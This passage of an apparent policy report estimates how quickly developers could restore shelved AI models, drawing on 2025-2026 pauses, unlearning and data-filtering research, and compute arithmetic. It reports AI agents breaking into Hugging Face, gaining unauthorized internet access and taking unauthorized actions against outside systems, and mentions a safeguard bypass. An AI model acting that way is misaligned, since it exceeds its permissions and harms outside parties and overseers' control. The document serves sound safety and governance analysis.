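The breakout figure also covered only one bomb. Brookings objected that this assumed Iran would risk a military strike for a single weapon. A country that wanted several would need longer. By contrast, a developer that has restored one AI model can copy the weights and run as many instances as its chips allow.

A short breakout time also does not show that a country intends to build a weapon. Iran's breakout time fell from twelve months to between three and six by June 2020, while the State Department judged that Iran was not working on a bomb. Rebuild time likewise measures how quickly a developer could rebuild the system if it decided to, and judging whether it is likely to do so requires other evidence.

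A rebuild time needs a date, because the same limits can cause a shorter delay later. US officials estimated that if Iran had gone back to obeying the deal, its breakout time would have risen again, but to less than a year. Iran had learned from running more advanced centrifuges, and dismantling them would not remove that knowledge. Similarly, engineers who have restored a model once, or have trained a better one since, will probably be quicker the next time.

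### Quantities that resemble the rebuild time

A rival's catch-up time is the time that another developer or country needs to reach the level at which the leader stopped. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of a pause between two countries, defines it as the number of months the leader could halt and stay ahead. The calendar lag is different: it is how long ago the leader was where the rival is now. In Gan's main example, the rival is six months behind but needs twelve months to catch up. At first it gets 81% of its progress by learning from the leader, and that help fades as the gap closes. Both times are inputs taken from a scenario and the 81% is calculated from the model, so none of these figures was measured.

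A developer's rebuild time can be much shorter than a rival's catch-up time, which is how long the rival needs to reach the same capability. The developer has built the system before and has files and experience that the rival may lack. A company with its weights in secure storage may be able to rebuild in a week while its nearest rival needs a year to catch up. If the company deletes the weights, its rebuild time goes up, but the rival's catch-up time stays the same. Once the rebuild time exceeds the catch-up time, the rival may well reach the capability before the company regains it.

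Response time is how long outsiders need to detect a rebuild, decide what to do and act. Gan splits it into a delay before detection and a delay before the response takes effect. Gan's "response window" is different. It is the time available for a response, and it shrinks in the model as computing power grows. Response time depends on inspectors, governments and lawyers, so a developer can lengthen its rebuild time by deleting files without making anyone else respond faster.

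The time horizon used to rate AI models is also given in minutes, hours or days, but it measures the difficulty of tasks. METR reports the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted as the time a skilled person would need for it. A model with a horizon of ten hours may finish such a task in minutes. Whatever the model's horizon, restoring it could take a developer an hour if the weights are on a server and a year if they are gone. The horizon could still be used to define the end of a rebuild, which might count as complete when the new system reaches the shelved system's horizon on the same set of tasks.

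### Breakout time as a research question for AI

Researchers have already applied the nuclear term "breakout time" to AI. Barnett and Scher (2025) list it among the open questions in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which sets out about 400 research questions for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favours an international halt to frontier AI development. They first define it as the time an actor would need for "particular prohibited AI activities", and later as the time to succeed "once efforts start in earnest". Only the later definition gives a starting event, and that event may come after the decision to rebuild. Preparations made before efforts start in earnest, such as the 30 days of repairs in the invented example, might not count.

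Barnett and Scher mostly ask about countries that lack some of the hardware. They ask how long China or North Korea would need to produce a chip comparable to Nvidia's H100, a processor for training AI, from various states of their supply chains. They also ask how long a state would need to build a secret data centre, and how long an actor would need to reach a given model capability from different starting points. The answers would give durations for the slow steps in a rebuild, which a developer faces after losing its chips. Barnett and Scher also ask how much secret improvements in training methods would change these times, how governments could lengthen them, and how long they need to be.

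Barnett and Scher come closest to the case of a shelved model when they discuss rolling capabilities back. They write that if AI systems can automate AI research, breakout times may be very short even for an actor with little computing power. Countries might then have to delete those systems and go back to weaker ones. Barnett and Scher ask how a country could prove to others that it had done so, and expect this to be difficult to check.

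## Restarting a system whose weights were kept

A developer that kept a shelved system's finished weights can restore it fastest, because it only needs to load them onto chips and check that the model works. AI companies stopped and restarted several of their most advanced systems in 2026, which gives some evidence of how long this takes. The evidence is indirect because the companies spent much of each stop waiting for permission or building new safeguards, and an estimate of the rebuild time has to exclude that time.

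### The technical work

To restart a model, engineers have to find chips for it, read the weights from storage and confirm that the model runs as before. Reading the weights is quick. At an assumed 10 gigabytes per second, the two terabytes of a trillion-weight model take 2,000 ÷ 10 = 200 seconds. If a checkpoint for resuming training stores each weight and two running averages at four bytes apiece, it comes to 12 terabytes and takes 20 minutes to read. Even a single slow hard disk, reading at 0.2 gigabytes per second, could supply the finished weights in under three hours.

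Finding the chips can take longer, particularly if a training run needs tens of thousands of them linked together and the company is using them for other work. If the company has changed its software since the stop, engineers may have to adapt the old model or restore the old software. Testing can be short, because the weights haven't changed since they passed the capability test. Engineers can confirm this with a checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents, and then run a few sample tasks.

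Suppose a company needs P days to get permission, S days to prepare safeguards and R days for the technical restart. If it works on permission and safeguards at the same time, and begins the restart once it has both, the stop lasts

D = max(P, S) + R

where max(P, S) is the larger of the two waits. With P = 20, S = 14 and R = 1, the stop lasts 21 days although the technical work takes one. R can never exceed D, even if engineers do some of the technical work during the wait, because all of it still falls within the stop.

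### Stops and restarts in 2025 and 2026

| Dates | What stopped | What the developer kept | Length | What ended the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-4o in ChatGPT | The model, still in service for programmers | Days | OpenAI changed its mind after users complained |
| 12 June to 1 July 2026 | All customers' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Both models | 19 days for Fable 5 | The US government lifted its export controls |
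| From July 2026 | An OpenAI research prototype | The model, in encrypted form | Open | No restart announced by 29 July |
| Between July and 18 August 2026 | OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | The models | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and monitoring |
| Until 28 August 2026 | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The model it was training or about to train | At least 10 days | New safety and security requirements in place |
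| Summer 2026 | Anthropic's higher-risk training environments | The models and the environments | Several weeks, longer for some | New monitoring and manual review |
| 20 September to 1 October 2026 | OpenAI's reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | The models | 11 days | Security tests and repairs |
| November 2026 to January 2027, as planned | The start of base-model training for Anthropic's next model | Everything needed to start | At least six weeks | Open |

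GPT-4o is the mildest case. OpenAI removed the model from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and restored it to paying users within days because many of them had complained. Programmers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API throughout, so the company did not have to load the weights again. It only had to decide to restore the model and put it back on ChatGPT's menu, and the decision probably took most of those few days.

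### Waiting for a government

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on both after learning of a way to bypass some of Fable 5's safeguards. The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm and barred all foreign nationals from the models, including the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every customer.

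Anthropic said on the first evening that it was working to restore access to the models as soon as possible. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The company therefore lacked permission for 18 of the 19 days, and needed at most about one more day to reopen the service. The government approved some US organisations to use Mythos 5 on 26 June, and Anthropic had restored their access by 30 June, so that restart took at most four days. Customers who used Fable 5 through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait longer, since Anthropic promised them access only "as quickly as possible".

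Anthropic also built a new safeguard during the suspension, a classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) trained to recognise the reported bypass. The company says the classifier now blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards. CBS News' *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions* quotes Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, as writing that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Neither account gives the day the classifier was ready. If Anthropic finished it in the first week, the government's review caused most of the delay, but if it was finished on 29 June, the engineering may have caused most of it.

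The model may have kept running throughout. Engineers probably had to send requests to Fable 5 to test the classifier against the reported technique, and the order did not bar Anthropic's American staff from using it. If the model stayed in use inside the company, the 19 days measure only how long customers went without it.

### Waiting for safeguards

OpenAI first halted training in the summer of 2026 because its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It immediately stopped running frontier models on its research machines wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It restored a more limited way to execute code "fairly quickly" and then checked each piece of work before letting it resume. Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release stopped for two weeks.

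Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that work on customer-facing products continued during the pause, and OpenAI wrote in September that the pause had not halted all research. Some of this work presumably used chips freed by the halted training, but OpenAI does not report how long it took to return them to training.

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber abilities in Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. It then paused all internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Eleven days later, a significant number of tasks were still waiting for engineers to move them into better-isolated environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, so a task's wait depended partly on its priority. The company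 said the moves required substantial engineering and had caused "great cost and delays".

OpenAI kept some larger runs on hold after the two-week pause ended. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company restarted the largest one on 28 August, once the new requirements were in place, while some smaller experimental runs were still on hold. It is unclear when the hold on the largest run began. The run was already on hold on 18 August, so the hold lasted at least ten days, and it may have lasted several weeks if it began soon after the July break-in. It is also unclear whether training had begun before the hold. On 18 August OpenAI called it the "largest planned" run, but on 1 September it wrote that it had "restarted" a run it had paused earlier. Engineers could have resumed from a checkpoint only if training had already begun; otherwise, 28 August was a delayed start and provides no evidence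 about resuming.

The new safeguards also make training slower or more expensive. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the model activity it covers. If a 60-day run used all its computing power on such activity, the same chips would need 72 days with monitoring. The real effect would be smaller, because reinforcement learning also uses computing power to update the weights. A developer could avoid this delay by abandoning its safeguards, and an estimate of the shortest rebuild time should allow for that.

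A developer can pause some training environments without stopping the whole run, since the model can keep training in the others. Anthropic paused its higher-risk environments after models under test had taken unauthorized actions against outside systems. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that the pause lasted several weeks and gave the company time to add real-time monitoring and better isolate its test systems. By 31 August most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments still needed a manual review or updated monitoring tools.

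Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and assigned researchers who normally train base models to work on safeguards. Each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work. During such a period, a company has the people it would need for a rebuild, but it must first decide to take them off the security work.

### The eleven-day halt

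OpenAI halted training again in September, after a research model gained internet access it was not supposed to have. This time it also halted internal use of its frontier models. It resumed both on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That puts the start on 20 September. The press initially linked the pause to a disclosure on Friday 25 September about OpenAI's agents on US government websites, and Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, a Norwegian wire report, places the decision a few hours after that disclosure. Counted from 25 September, the pause lasted only six days. OpenAI may have stopped one run first and the rest later, in which case the length of the pause depends on the run.

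During the halt, OpenAI used teams of AI agents to look for weaknesses in its research environments, repaired what they found, and improved its systems for monitoring models and shutting them down. Some models were therefore running, although the reports do not identify them. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the groups it had patched all of those that affected its production safeguards, but that the groups had not verified the repairs.

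In both OpenAI halts, the company set the condition for restarting and judged when it had met it. It could have restarted earlier by deciding that weaker safeguards were enough. In the Fable 5 suspension, a government controlled the decision, but the barrier was legal, and Anthropic had the means to switch the model on at any time.

### Stops without a restart

OpenAI also stopped the unreleased research prototype involved in the July break-in. The company said it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Of all the stops, this comes closest to the "kept and restorable" state. To restart the prototype, engineers would need the decryption key, a change in the access rules and enough chips. With the key at hand, this could take a few hours. OpenAI did not say who holds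 the key or what it would take to persuade them.

Anthropic's latest delay will not show how quickly a developer could restore an old model, because the delayed model has not been trained yet and the company chooses how long to wait. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed training the base model for its next system by at least six weeks, from November to January. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that no incident prompted the delay and that the company wanted more time to improve its safeguards. Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei acknowledged that they will make up for some of the delay but far from all of it, in notes summarised by UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Anthropic may extend the delay in January.

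Amodei also introduced a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help to build its successors, though he had recommended 60 to 90 days. The model is finished and can do the work from the first day, so the technical restart time is practically zero and the delay comes entirely from the rule.

### How far the intervals limit the rebuild time

For a finished model, the length of a stop is an upper bound on the technical rebuild time. Fable 5's stop lasted 19 days, but Anthropic restored service about one day after receiving permission, which lowers the bound to about one day. An outsider who took 19 days as the typical return time would greatly overestimate how much warning they would get if a company ignored its orders.

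The training halts support a narrower conclusion, because resuming a run does not finish it. Suppose a company stops a run with 40 days of training left and resumes it 11 days later. On the day training resumes, the model can do only what it could do when the run stopped, and any ability that would emerge at the end of the run is still 40 days away. The 11 days are therefore an upper bound on the time to resume training, but not on the rebuild time for an ability the model did not yet have.

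These stops were also short, and most of the teams expected to resume work. Their chips were still in place and their engineers remembered how everything worked. After a stop of several years, a company might have replaced the chips and lost the engineers, and the 2026 dates don't show how much time that would add.

OpenAI disclosed its 28 August restart four days later and its 1 October restart 22 days later, so public announcements are a poor way to time a restart. A company could give a much better figure from its own logs, which should show when it received the last approval, when the chips became free, when the weights finished loading and when the model passed its test. If engineers prepared while waiting for approval, the interval from approval to test would leave out some of that work. A restart drill that began without preparation would give a more accurate figure.

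## Measuring how fast a removed ability returns

A developer that has the finished weights can restart a system within about a day. To lengthen that delay, it may train the dangerous ability out of the model and erase the original version. The time needed for relearning (training the ability back in) then depends largely on the removal method. Researchers have compared the main methods by trying to reverse them.

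### Ways to take an ability out

Refusal training teaches a model to decline dangerous requests by showing it examples paired with refusals, but it does not remove the dangerous ability. Users can sometimes get past the refusals with unusual prompts, and anyone who holds the weights can train the model to stop refusing. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, further training on a few dozen examples undoes even tamper-resistant training within minutes.

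Unlearning is further training that targets the stored knowledge itself. The developer prepares a "forget set" of texts on the dangerous subject and a "retain set" of texts on everything else. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, test a simple version called gradient difference, which adjusts the weights to minimise

L = −L_forget + L_retain

where the two terms on the right are the model's average loss on each set. The minus sign rewards bad predictions on the forget set, while the other term protects the rest of the model's knowledge. A second method, RMU, works on the numbers that pass between the layers of the network. When the model reads text from the forget set, RMU pushes these numbers towards a random direction, so that the later layers have little to work with.

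Data filtering removes dangerous material before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built a filter to remove biology documents that could help someone make a weapon. It flagged every document that contained at least two of 6,178 technical terms, and a small classifier then decided which of these to remove. The process used less than 1% of the computing power of training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed everything flagged, about 8% of the documents. In a trial, the list of terms caught 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, lose less harmless text by removing individual words and phrases and keeping the rest of the document.

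Localization confines the knowledge to one part of the network, which the developer deletes after training. Cloud and colleagues introduced the idea in *Gradient Routing* (2024). They trained a 0.7-billion-weight model so that what it learned from 20 virology terms went into a small reserved area. After they deleted that area and retrained the model on some virology, its loss on texts related to bioweapons was still 0.182 higher than before the deletion, but its loss on ordinary texts was only 0.032 higher.

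Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined the method at Anthropic and found that it works well even with badly labelled data. They trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish, reserved part of its network for Spanish, and left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled. From those 144 million tokens (word fragments), the rest of the network learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from about one million. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have trained on all of it with no part reserved for Spanish. Once the reserved part handles Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mostly changes that part.

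An ability counts as removed only if the developer deletes every copy of the reserved area. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) build such areas as modules, so that a company can switch an ability on for trusted customers and off for everyone else. In their 800-million-weight model, each module has 49 million weights, which fit in a file of about 100 megabytes. A developer that keeps the file can restore the ability in the time it takes to load it.

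Finally, a developer can apply unlearning to the old model and then distil it into a new network that starts from random weights.

A developer has to decide whether to use filtering or localization before it trains the base model. If it discovers the danger only in the finished system, it can still use refusal training, unlearning or distillation, or start again with filtered data.

### Why a hidden ability comes back faster

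Two models can behave identically even though only one has lost the ability. Lee and colleagues showed this with a 100-million-weight model trained on equal amounts of English and Korean. They trained a second model of the same design on English alone, then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two gave almost the same answers. They did the same with a new network that started from random weights.

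All three models now seemed equally unable to process Korean. But when the researchers trained them on Korean for up to 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model relearned it quickly, while the new network learned about as slowly as the model that had never been trained on the language. The result was the same when they removed multiplication and division from a model that could also add and subtract.

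The likely explanation is that further training changes a network only as much as necessary. The bilingual model could behave as if it knew no Korean by suppressing that ability, so most of what it had learned stayed in the weights, and a little training on Korean undid the suppression. The new network had no such ability to suppress, because it learned only from outputs that contained almost no Korean.

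An inspector who only asks a model questions therefore can't tell whether its developer has removed an ability or hidden it, even if the model is not underperforming on purpose. To find out, the inspector has to try to bring the ability back. Shilov and colleagues cite Deeb and Roger's 2024 paper, *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, as evidence that further training can often recover what unlearning has suppressed.

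### Relearning cost

The relearning cost of an altered model is the further training it needs to return to the original model's score. In symbols,

K(M) = the least further training after which model M scores at least S

where S is the original score. Researchers count the training in steps, examples, tokens or FLOP. Steps are the least useful unit for comparisons between experiments, because one step may process 8 passages in one experiment and thousands in another.

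To judge how thorough a removal was, they compare the altered model with one that never had the ability:

relearning ratio = K(altered model) ÷ K(model that never had the ability)

A ratio near 0 means the developer has mostly hidden the ability, while a ratio near 1 means the model gets almost no advantage from having once had it.

This example uses numbers from Shilov and colleagues, who trained models with 254 million weights on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. They removed biology in four ways, including a weak filter that left out the biology articles and a strict one that also left out medicine, chemistry and environmental science. They then retrained each model on equal amounts of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything. The strictly filtered model serves here as the model that never had the ability.

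| How they removed biology | Biology tokens needed to relearn it | Relearning ratio | All relearning tokens as a share of original training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning (RMU) | 13 million | 13 ÷ 92 = 0.14 | 0.7% |
| Weak filter | 85 million | 85 ÷ 92 = 0.92 | 4.6% |
| Strict filter | 92 million | 1 | 5.0% |
| Localization and deletion | 92 million | 92 ÷ 92 = 1 | 5.0% |

By this measure, unlearning hid most of the biology, and localization removed it as thoroughly as the strict filter did. The ratios are approximate because the strictly filtered model was surely still trained on some biology in articles on other subjects. The other ratios might be lower if they were measured against a model trained on no biology at all.

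The last column matters more than the ratio for estimating rebuild time. Even the strictly filtered model caught up after extra training equal to 5% of the original run, because it had already learned English and much about the world. So even a ratio of 1, the best result a removal method can be expected to reach, may mean only a short delay. In all four cases, the developer would still count as keeping the capability because it would not need a new base model.

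### Results from larger models

O'Brien and colleagues trained several much larger models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens with or without the dangerous biology. They measured the knowledge safely with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on related but harmless facts. On the questions that other models could not guess from the answer options alone, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the strictly filtered one 35%. Random guessing would score 25%. On a harder version, in which the models could not compare the options, the scores were 36% and 24%.

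The researchers then trained the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens from relevant scientific papers. The filtered models resisted this training better than models protected by circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles how a network processes dangerous text. O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold advantage over earlier defences. However, the 305 million tokens are the length of their test, not the amount of training a filtered model would need to match the unfiltered one.

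In the same experiments, training on unrelated Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking but did not give the filtered models the missing knowledge. A developer that relies on unlearning and keeps selling the altered model could therefore restore the ability by accident during a routine update, and would need to repeat the capability test after each update.

Rathi and Radford studied how relearning changes with model size, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. In their largest models, with 1.8 billion weights, relearning medicine after unlearning with RMU took 13 times fewer tokens than after removing medical words from the training data, and 1.5 times fewer than after filtering out whole documents. With each method, larger models needed a smaller share of their original training compute to relearn medicine, and this share fell fastest after unlearning.

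The same paper reports a "7000×" slowdown, meaning that the filtered model predicts medical text about as badly as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. This figure measures the model's ability before relearning, not how long relearning takes. Relearning can be far quicker than the figure suggests because the model has already learned so much else.

Roland and colleagues extended localization to models with up to 5 billion weights, and to virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. They trained each model on about half a million tokens on the removed subject and measured how much of the ability returned. Models with a deleted module recovered about as little as filtered models and much less than unlearned ones. The researchers warn that this is a small amount of training, and that even filtered models should partly recover with substantially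 more.

Distillation can match filtering too, but at a price. Lee and colleagues found that they could save some of the cost by damaging the unlearned model instead of starting from random weights. They mixed its weights, θ, with random noise, N,

θ_new = (1 − α)θ + αβN

and then trained the damaged model to imitate the undamaged one. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old model they destroy, and β sets the strength of the noise. A higher α made relearning slower but the repair more expensive. At the strongest setting the result resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60–80% of the computing power. The gain was less clear on Google's Gemma 2 model with 2 billion weights, where the method lowered scores on a general knowledge test by about 5% and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they trained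 it too little, since they used only 0.015% as much data as Google had. A developer that wants to remove an ability thoroughly from a finished model should therefore expect to pay for most of a new training run.

Work from 2026 mostly confirms that unlearning alone is weak protection against retraining. In *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era*, nearly all of the lost WMDP score returned after 200 retraining steps on a 7-billion-weight model, and none of the three unlearning methods prevented this. *Spectral Unlearning* reports more encouraging results. It made models forget a tenth of a dataset, then retrained them on a tenth of the forgotten part. With the best method, the model recovered little more than one that had never seen the forgotten data. But the retraining was brief, and the test measured whether a model could complete answers it had memorised, which are easier to erase than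 a skill.

Filtering has also failed at least once. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a team at OpenAI found it ineffective in gpt-oss, a model whose weights the company had published. They suggest that the results may depend heavily on how a developer filters, though companies publish too little about their filters to compare them precisely.

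### How the test affects the result

Researchers can measure relearning by setting a target score and recording how much training a model needs to reach it, as Shilov and colleagues did, or by giving every model the same training and comparing their scores. The second method takes less compute but doesn't show how much training a model needs to relearn the ability. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) uses the second method, training every model on the same 50 documents for at most 500 steps. It claims only to rank the unlearning methods, since a stronger attempt would recover more from every model. The ranking can help a developer choose a method, but a regulator can't use it to estimate whether the ability would return in an hour or a month.

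The result also depends on the retraining settings. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) repeats one experiment with several training algorithms. With one, no model recovered anything, and with another, all the models also lost their general abilities. Either result could be mistaken for a successful removal when the retraining had failed. The choice of text mattered too, as indirect substitutes for the forgotten examples brought back far less than the examples themselves.

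A successful relearning experiment gives an upper bound on the training needed to restore the ability, because a more skilful team might have needed less. If the ability does not return, we learn only that one attempt failed. An evaluator should try several settings and report the one that restores the ability with the least training, just as the quickest route sets the rebuild time. The evaluator should also run each setting on a model that never had the ability. If even direct training on the subject teaches that model nothing, the setting is too weak to be informative.

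### Abilities that may not come apart

All of these experiments used models far smaller than the best commercial systems, and most measured knowledge. WMDP consists of factual questions, some of which test very little. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the full biology set. Their unfiltered model scored only 43% on the harder questions, so regaining that score would not show that a model could help anyone make a weapon.

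A model may also not need to relearn the facts. When O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models did well on biology questions they could not otherwise answer. If the capability test lets the model search the internet, a filtered model might pass with no further training, so the measured amount of retraining would be zero. Adding circuit breaking made the models worse at using such passages, but retraining combined with a helpful passage overcame every defence they tried.

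Filtering seems to work best when it covers an entire field of science or engineering. Casper and colleagues report that it has been less durable for narrow scientific topics and for tendencies such as producing abusive text. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise facts come from a small set of documents, while a tendency doesn't depend on precise knowledge and can emerge without those documents. If so, filtering would not have fixed the fault that led OpenAI to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, which was a tendency to overstep a user's permissions.

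Cyber skill is probably harder to separate from a model's general abilities than biology is. To break into a network, a model has to read code, notice mistakes in it, operate a computer and keep trying when something fails, and programmers want the same abilities in a coding assistant. Even if a developer filtered out every text about hacking, the model might still work out much of it from what remains. If the developer removed the general abilities too, the model would have little commercial value. Casper and colleagues list offensive and defensive cyber skills as a case where it is unknown whether filtering can remove one and leave the other.

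The existing cyber experiments do not settle this. Lee and colleagues tested their method on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, and Roland and colleagues measured how well a model predicted research papers on the subject. A model can do badly at both and still be good at finding flaws in software. Topics overlap even in much simpler material. When Roland and colleagues removed one topic from a collection of children's stories, the filtered model still predicted stories on that topic as well as an ordinary model 65% of the way through its training, presumably because it had learned most of what it needed from the other stories.

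Relearning a capability of this kind may take little training, whichever method the developer uses. It may take even less if the developer trains the model to program better for ordinary customers while the system is shelved. A test of relearning would have to include this harmless training as well as training on hacking.

### From tokens to hours

The cost of the relearning attempts in *Deep Ignorance* shows how little delay a strong result may give a developer with many chips. Each attempt took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200s, or 34 chip-hours. Training the model in the first place had taken 15,632 hours on H100s, a closely related chip, so the attempt cost about 0.2% as much. O'Brien and colleagues had trained the model on 128 H100s. If the work divided perfectly among them, the same attempt would take

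34 ÷ 128 = 0.27 hours

or about 16 minutes. In practice it would take longer, because each step has to wait for the one before it, and each processed only 16 passages. With one passage per chip, 16 chips would need about two hours. To use all 128 well, the engineers would have to process more passages in each step, which might change how fast the model learns.

The sum for a frontier model has to rest on assumptions. Training takes roughly 6 FLOP per weight per token, so giving a model with a trillion weights the same 305 million tokens would take

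6 × 10¹² × 3.05 × 10⁸ ≈ 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP

Suppose the developer uses 10,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number that OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra, and each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. They would finish in about eight minutes. If recovering the ability took a hundred times as much text, they would finish in 13 hours. A more cautious assumption is that the larger model, like the small Wikipedia model, would need 5% of its original training. If that training took 90 days on the same chips, relearning would take four and a half days. Rathi and Radford's results suggest that the percentage would be smaller for a larger model, though they observed this only in models of up to 1.8 billion weights.

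These figures cover only the training. The developer also has to free up chips, gather suitable text and run the capability test. O'Brien and colleagues expect good text to be the main obstacle for outsiders, because the WMDP questions and texts cost over $200,000 to produce. A developer that filtered its own data has an advantage, because its filter has already picked out the relevant documents. If it erased those documents but kept the unfiltered collection, it could run the filter again. Filtering in *Deep Ignorance* took about a day and a half on 80 H100s, or about 2,900 chip-hours, roughly 85 times as many as the relearning attempt.

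## Estimating the time to retrain after the weights are deleted

Once a developer has erased every copy of a system's weights, including the base model and the checkpoints, it has to train a new base model from the recipe and then repeat the post-training. Training the base model is usually the longest step, and four numbers determine how long it takes:

t = C ÷ (N × s × u)

Here C is the computation needed for training, in FLOP, N is the number of chips, s is each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and u is the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice. This share stays well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or results from other chips.

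Suppose a base model needs 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the developer has 200,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and achieve 40% of that. Then

t = 5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (200,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 6.25 × 10⁶ seconds

or about 72 days.

| What changes | Training time |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 72 days |
| The model needs twice as much computation | 145 days |
| The developer has 100,000 chips | 145 days |
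| The developer has 20,000 chips | 723 days |
| Each chip is 2.5 times as fast | 29 days |
| The chips achieve 30% of their speed | 96 days |
| The chips achieve 50% of their speed | 58 days |

In practice, doubling the number of chips cuts training time by somewhat less than half, because more chips have to exchange results and each spends longer waiting.

The developer can read all four numbers from its own logs, but outsiders have to estimate some of them. Chip makers publish the speed of their products, and 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is roughly the rated speed of an Nvidia H100. A few developers report the share of that speed they achieve. Outsiders know much less about C and N. OpenAI said it used more than 100,000 GPUs for GPT-6 Astra, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has published how much computation it used to train its 2026 models. The figure of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is about what outside analysts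 estimated for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, so the largest models of 2026 may well need more.

These uncertainties multiply. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure of C to within a factor of 2, of N to within a factor of 1.5 and of u to within a factor of 1.25. If the errors are independent and follow lognormal curves, the combined factor is

exp √((ln 2)² + (ln 1.5)² + (ln 1.25)²) ≈ 2.3

The training time then has a 90% range of 31 to 166 days. The 5th percentile is less than half the central estimate.

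### Checking the formula against real runs

Most detailed figures on training time come from developers that publish their models' weights, and are for models much smaller than the best closed systems of 2026. In 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported how long it took to turn its existing base model, V3, into R1, a model trained to reason at length. The reinforcement learning ran on 512 chips, for about 198 hours on a first version and 80 hours on the final one. Training V3 took just under two months on 2,048 chips in 2024.

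Meta published enough about Llama 3.1, a 2024 model with 405 billion weights, to test the formula. Training took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on up to 16,000 H100s, which achieved around 40% of their rated speed. The formula gives 69 days from these inputs. Meta also reported 30.84 million chip-hours, or 80 days on 16,000 chips. The formula's estimate is about 14% too low, probably in part because it leaves out interruptions and periods when the run used its chips less efficiently.

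Interruptions become more frequent as the number of chips grows. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or nearly eight a day. If 200,000 chips failed at the same rate per chip, the run would be interrupted about every 15 minutes. A run of that size can finish only if software replaces faulty machines and resumes from a checkpoint with little human help. A developer that kept this software could reuse it, while a newcomer would have to write it.

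DeepSeek's base model took roughly a tenth as much computation to train as Meta's, yet the two runs differed in length by only a few weeks. Developers choose a model's size partly to suit the chips they have and how long they are willing to wait. The typical run length of two or three months therefore reflects planning as much as technical limits, and a developer that has acquired more chips since the first run could repeat it in less time.

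### The steps around the run

The 72 days cover only the base model. Suppose the developer in the example still has its staff, its chips and an archive of the recipe, and needs the following times for each step:

| Step | Time | What has to come first |
|---|---|---|
| Restore the code and data from the archive | 10 days | Nothing |
| Check them with small trial runs | 10 days | The code and data |
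| Free the chips from other work | 20 days | Nothing |
| Repair the training environments and graders | 30 days | Nothing |
| Train the base model | 72 days | The trial runs and the chips |
| Make up for interruptions | 11 days | Part of the same run |
| Post-training | 40 days | The base model and the environments |
| Capability test | 7 days | Post-training |

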